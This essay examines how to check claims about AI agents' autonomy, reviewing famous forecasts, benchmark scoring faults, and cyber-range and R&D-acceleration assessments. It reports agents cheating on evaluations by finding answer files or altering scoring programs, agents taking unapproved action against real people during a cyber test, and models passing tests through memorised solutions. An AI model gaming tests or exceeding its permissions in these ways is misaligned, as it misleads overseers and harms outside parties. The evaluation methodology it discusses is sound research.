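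In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, which would have reached the same level around November. But it judged that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

The count of ten thousand flaws is hard to interpret because it has nothing to be compared with. The number of flaws a model finds depends partly on how much code people give it and how much they spend on the search. An older model with the same code and budget might have found 2,000 of them or 9,000, and those results would support very different conclusions about Mythos Preview. An attack is easier to assess because it either works or does not.

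Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was a leap at exploiting flaws, though the ability did not stay unusual for long. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. The evidence does not yet show whether Mythos Preview was also a leap at finding flaws.

### The decade of the agent

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, voiced a well-known doubt on Patel's podcast in October 2025, when he spoke of "overpredictions going on in the industry". Newport quotes him as saying that what others were calling the year of agents was "more accurately described as the Decade of the Agent".

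Karpathy's prediction was about agents that a company could treat like an employee or an intern. These would need to remember what they had learned and operate a computer well, and he expected those problems to take about a decade to solve. People often shorten his prediction to the claim that useful agents were ten years away, but he already used coding agents daily and called them impressive. He also said that agents had been little help with nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, which he had written almost entirely by hand.

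The evidence at the time supported his claim. That same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the freelance projects.

Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed within about two months. In January 2026 he wrote that in November he had done about 80% of his programming by hand, with automatic completion, and that by December agents were doing about 80% of it. In February he said that coding agents basically did not work before December and basically had worked since. This is one programmer's impression rather than a measurement, and METR's trials show that programmers can badly misjudge their own gains. But Karpathy had little reason to exaggerate his own mistake, and other evidence from that winter also shows coding agents improving quickly.

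The rest of his view has held up better so far. The best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, and when Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work in the autumn, none met the standard for an employee. Agents have become much better at using a computer, but these tests do not measure whether one can learn a job over several months, as an intern does.

Karpathy's forecast was wrong about coding. For other work, it runs until about 2035, but it is too vague to test as stated because he did not say which jobs an agent would have to do, or how well, to count as an employee. Someone could, however, turn his list of missing abilities into tests.

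Gary Marcus made a stronger sceptical claim when he told Newport that the technology behind these agents would never deliver what the companies promised. Evidence could refute that prediction but never confirm it, because it has no end date. Karpathy took the greater risk by giving a time period for his.

### Verdicts on the five claims

These five chosen examples illustrate patterns, but they can't show how often such claims are wrong. All five are famous, and claims often become famous because they startled people or failed in public. A cautious forecast that quietly came true would probably be left out of any such list. Estimating the failure rate would require collecting claims as people made them, before anyone knew the results.

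| Claim | Evidence at the time | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" | Few agents on sale, and those unreliable | More companies use agents, but the share reporting any profit from AI stayed just under 40% | Too vague to test as worded; wrong for companies in general |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of the code in three to six months | Claude had written a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code | More than 80% at Anthropic after 14 months; about half in surveys of programmers | Wrong for the industry; roughly right but early for Anthropic |
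| Weil, October 2025: GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | The solutions were already in published papers | Other OpenAI models solved open problems in 2026 | Wrong |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking ability | Mostly the company's own tests | A real jump in exploiting flaws, an unclear gain in finding them | Right about exploiting flaws; unproven about finding them |
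| Karpathy, October 2025: agents that work like employees are about a decade away | The best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects | Coding agents became useful to him by December 2025; agents still fall short in other work | Wrong about coding; too vague to test for other work |

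## How can a claim about autonomy be checked?

Many product announcements are as vague as Altman's prediction that agents might join the workforce. For example, a software company might announce that its agent "handles refund requests autonomously" for online shops. A shop owner, journalist or investor could check the claim in seven steps.

1. Restate the claim so that it could be false. An agent that settles one request in ten also "handles refund requests", so almost no result could contradict the announcement. A testable version would be that the agent correctly settles at least 80% of a shop's requests, and that no employee touches those cases before the money goes out.
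2. Identify the model, scaffold, budget and date. A test result applies only to that combination. If the company has since switched to a cheaper model, its customers are buying something that nobody has tested.
3. Find out what people did before, during and after the run. An employee might have removed the complicated requests beforehand, approved payments along the way or reversed the wrong ones a week later.
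4. Ask how the company chose the tasks and how many attempts it made. A random sample of last month's requests is much better than 20 hand-picked ones. If the agent had five attempts at each request and any success counted, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time would score about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent.
5. Compare the agent with a person or a simpler program. If 70% of requests concern unopened goods returned within 30 days, a short script could approve those, and the agent's 80% is a much smaller achievement than it seems.
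6. Inspect the scoring. A program that checks only whether the customer received the money would count a payment to a fraudster as a success.
7. Look for repetition by outsiders. The best evidence would come from a second shop that tried the agent on its own requests and had no stake in the result.

The first four steps may require only an email to the company. A company's refusal to answer is a reason to give its claim little weight, though it does not prove the claim false. The company may also answer falsely, as Nate allegedly did to its investors, so logs of the runs are better evidence than a summary.

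### When the scoring is wrong

A widely trusted benchmark can have serious scoring faults for years. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers check each candidate problem, and its scores became a standard part of model announcements. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests rejected correct solutions, and the models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

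To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need. For example, one problem involves changing how a program reads Python code, and its tests check for a new function called "get_annotation". That name is not in the description, so an agent that solves the problem but chooses another name fails. In 26 other problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

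The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 had trouble with. Still, those 82 problems are 16% of the full 500. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Small differences between the leading models' scores were therefore very weak evidence of which model was better.

Prior exposure to the problems, by contrast, raises scores. The problems come from public software projects, and AI developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems.

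GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes, which mention a setting that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score's rise over the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, but prior exposure could also have helped with ordinary problems, where nobody would notice it.

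OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. But it was criticising its own work, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an entry in a directory of benchmarks, also labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure.

Some agent benchmarks have given credit for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers faults to look for in a benchmark's tasks, scoring and reporting. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%. Some customers in those tasks ask for things the airline's rules forbid. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, which is also the result when an agent never replies.

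Zhu and colleagues found that faults like these could distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true success rate of 20% might appear as 40%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate by 33%. Running a program that does nothing through a new benchmark takes a few minutes and would catch the worst cases.

#### Agents that cheat

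An agent can also pass a sound test by cheating, for example by finding the answer file or altering the scoring program. Suppose two agents have the same published score of 60 out of 100 tasks, but the first cheated on 3 of its passes and the second on 30. The first completed 57 tasks and the second only 30.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A final score does not reveal cheating, so somebody has to read the logs of what the agent did. Logs can also contain events that matter more than the score. During one routine cyber evaluation, AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations.

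According to Lassiter and Bent, Kapoor and colleagues proposed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025 partly because agents often exploit shortcuts and existing evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. The leaderboard runs agents on nine benchmarks with the same software, publishes more than one measure of their performance and analyses their logs automatically. Automatic analysis is much cheaper than human review, but it needs checking too, since the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index gave inflated pass rates.

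### When a test understates an agent

An evaluator who elicits an agent's abilities poorly, with a bad scaffold, too few tokens or the wrong tools, may make the opposite error and conclude that the model cannot do something it can. AISI found that raising compute limits changes the capability it measures, how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve.

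A spending limit can hide progress. Suppose a new model can solve a hard task for $15 of computing, while an older one cannot solve it at any price. With a limit of $10 per attempt, both fail, and the evaluator reports no improvement. With a limit of $20, the new model succeeds. Reported failures therefore need the same scrutiny as reported successes.

How much effort an evaluator should put into getting good results from an agent depends on the claim. To find out whether a model could be dangerous, the evaluator should look for its best performance, because someone determined to misuse it would do the same. A shop owner needs to know how the agent performs with the vendor's normal settings and an ordinary employee in charge. A score obtained by specialists who spent two weeks adjusting the scaffold would overstate how well the agent would work in the shop.

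### Whether the test measures autonomy

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Accurate scoring doesn't guarantee this. For example, a refund agent that approves every request would settle 100% of them without human help, but that result wouldn't show that the agent has any judgement.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) used this idea to rate 19 studies of properties that could make AI hard to control. One property was situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Some researchers test for it by checking whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated. But a model may recognise a public benchmark because it saw the questions in training, so such a test could be measuring memory instead of awareness.

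The review also considered *content validity*, whether a test covers all the important parts of the property, and *external validity*, whether the result holds in other settings. Three of its authors independently rated each study on all three types of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", then settled disagreements by majority vote.

Uuk and colleagues define *agency* as acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, using tools and pursuing goals. Of two METR studies of how well agents complete technical tasks, one was rated "insufficient" for construct validity as evidence of agency. The other, which covered more fields, was rated "proceed with caution".

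A good measure of task completion can be a poor measure of agency, because an agent could complete a well-specified programming task without being able to choose its own goals or change its plans in an unfamiliar situation. These ratings therefore do not mean that METR measured task completion badly.

The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Uuk and colleagues estimate that a stricter rater would call the evidence for agency "speculative" and a more generous one would call it "highly plausible". They also assessed only studies of models released up to mid-2025. But stronger models do not fix a badly designed test, and external validity was the most widespread weakness. Uuk and colleagues made 25 assessments, because some studies covered more than one property, and did not rate external validity as reasonable in any of them.

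### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single method answers every question about an agent, and a method that is nearly useless for one claim may be ideal for another.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The agent completed the task at least once | How often it succeeds, and with how much help |
| Benchmark | How often it succeeds on a fixed set of tasks, compared with other agents | Whether the result holds for less tidy work |
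| Long open-ended trial | What goes wrong over days or weeks, and when people have to step in | How often the same thing would happen again |
| Field experiment | Whether access to the agent changes people's speed or the quality of their work | What the agent could do alone |
| Deployment records | What people let the agent do, and how often they interrupt it | Whether the work was correct, and what would have happened without the agent |

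One genuine success refutes the claim that AI can never do something. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, nobody needed to know its success rate, because mathematicians could check the proof. Devin's Upwork video was much weaker evidence, because Cognition used it to suggest that the agent could do such jobs regularly.

A long, open-ended trial can reveal problems that a benchmark's designer would not think to include, such as an AI manager that approves nearly every request for lenient treatment. Kapoor and colleagues' 2026 work on open-world evaluation concerns such trials. They are expensive, so researchers seldom repeat one enough times to calculate a success rate. Researchers also have to decide whether to help the agent past obstacles unrelated to its ability, such as a website that requires a phone number, and they should report all such help when they publish.

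Field experiments are the best way to test whether an agent saves time, because they assign access to it at random. METR's first trial with programmers exposed an error that researchers would have missed if they had relied on the participants' impressions. But such a trial measures how a person and an agent perform together. A company that wants to leave its agent unattended overnight would learn more from records of when people had to intervene, provided somebody also rechecks a sample of the finished work.

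### Two models and a simulated company network

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, is the hardest of the institute's *cyber ranges*, which are artificial networks for testing attacks safely. The Next Web ran the headline "GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours". A reader might conclude that anyone with a subscription can now break into any company's network within hours.

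AISI tested the much narrower claim that, in November 2026, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off could compromise this one network without human help, starting from the access it had been given. The test could have shown this claim to be false, since OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

#### Model, budget and number of attempts

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the dates of the GPT-6.2 Astra test as 10 to 13 November and reports these results:

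| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The "five hours" in the headline refers to the quickest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The typical run took about three times as long. The costs also show why elicitation matters. If AISI had limited each run to $50, and the quickest run was also the cheapest, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in one of its twelve attempts instead of all twelve.

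One GPT-6 Astra run is missing because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving it out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would still give a success rate of 92%.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still high. But all twelve attempts were on the same network, so they are evidence of consistent success on that network, not of success on others. One attempt on each of twelve different networks would be better evidence about companies in general.

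#### What people did

AISI built Zero Energy over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak path for models to find. In Zero Energy, any route the models took was unintended, as AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This greatly improves construct validity, because a model that follows a planted path may only be good at puzzles. AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

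Nobody helped the models during the runs, but a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this as a head start. The error weakens any conclusion about how hard the network would be to compromise from the intended starting point. It matters less for the comparison between models, because if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, that access was not enough on its own to succeed. Rerunning the test without the error would show how much difference it made.

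#### Safeguards and defenders

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public product. Turning them off was the right way to measure what the model can do, which matters if someone steals the model or gets around its restrictions, but it makes the results a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

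The network also had no security team watching it. AISI's ranges have generally lacked "active defenders and defensive tooling, and alert penalties", so a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. In a well-defended company, someone might notice an intruder within 15 hours and lock it out. The result is more worrying for an organisation that has nobody watching at night. When the UK government introduced AISI's first report on AI trends in 2025, it likewise said that the report covered controlled tests and did not assess real-world risks.

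OpenAI rates both models as having reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and AISI said its results support this. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". Zero Energy is reasonable evidence of the second ability, within the limits of a simulation, but it cannot establish the first because it is only one artificial network.

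#### Results from another evaluator

The security company Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra on different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, full attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

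Irregular did not repeat AISI's test, and these figures do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, but they support AISI's finding of a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on most of the hard challenges and every elite one, which use real software and hardware, so it is harder to take 11 out of 11 as a sign that the model always succeeds.

AISI's main claim is well supported. The models compromised a more secure network than earlier models could, and they did it alone. The claim that they worked alone is better supported than most companies' claims about their agents, because an outside body set the task and ran the test. It is still unknown whether the models could do the same to a company with alert defenders. The obvious next test would be a cyber range with a security team defending it.

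### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

AISI could publish its main results, but some of the most important evidence about AI is inside the companies. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to check such evidence without making it public. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

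METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure varies a lot with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
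| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Even if the pace is now "twice as fast", AI may have caused only part of the increase. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would leave about 20% to other causes. It considers the 80% very uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

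Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but withholding the details also protects the company from criticism of its data. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they would not know from an ordinary company announcement.

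The outside access did change what the public knows. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was compatible with 1.97, but many readers would have imagined a figure closer to 1.5.

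METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and its own research on how badly people answer such surveys.

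METR depends on Anthropic's permission for this kind of work, which could make it reluctant to be harsh. It has repeatedly disagreed with the company in public, and that is some reassurance. A second evaluator with the same access would be more reassuring, because readers could compare two independent judgements even if neither evaluator could publish the data.

Buyers of most agents have much less information than a partly redacted assessment would give them. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 deployed agent systems and what their developers disclosed about them. About 70% had published documentation and about half had published code, but only 19% disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. The next edition (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 prominent agents, and the developers of 25 of them disclosed no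 internal safety results.

The index is about safety more than success rates, and an undisclosed test may still have taken place. But the lack of disclosure makes the early steps of checking difficult, because they normally rely on a published evaluation to identify the model, the tools and the test conditions. A customer can supply some of the missing evidence. The shop owner in the invented example could run the refund agent on 200 randomly chosen past requests with payments switched off, then have an experienced employee judge its decisions alongside a colleague's without knowing who made each one. If the agent got 80% right, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points.
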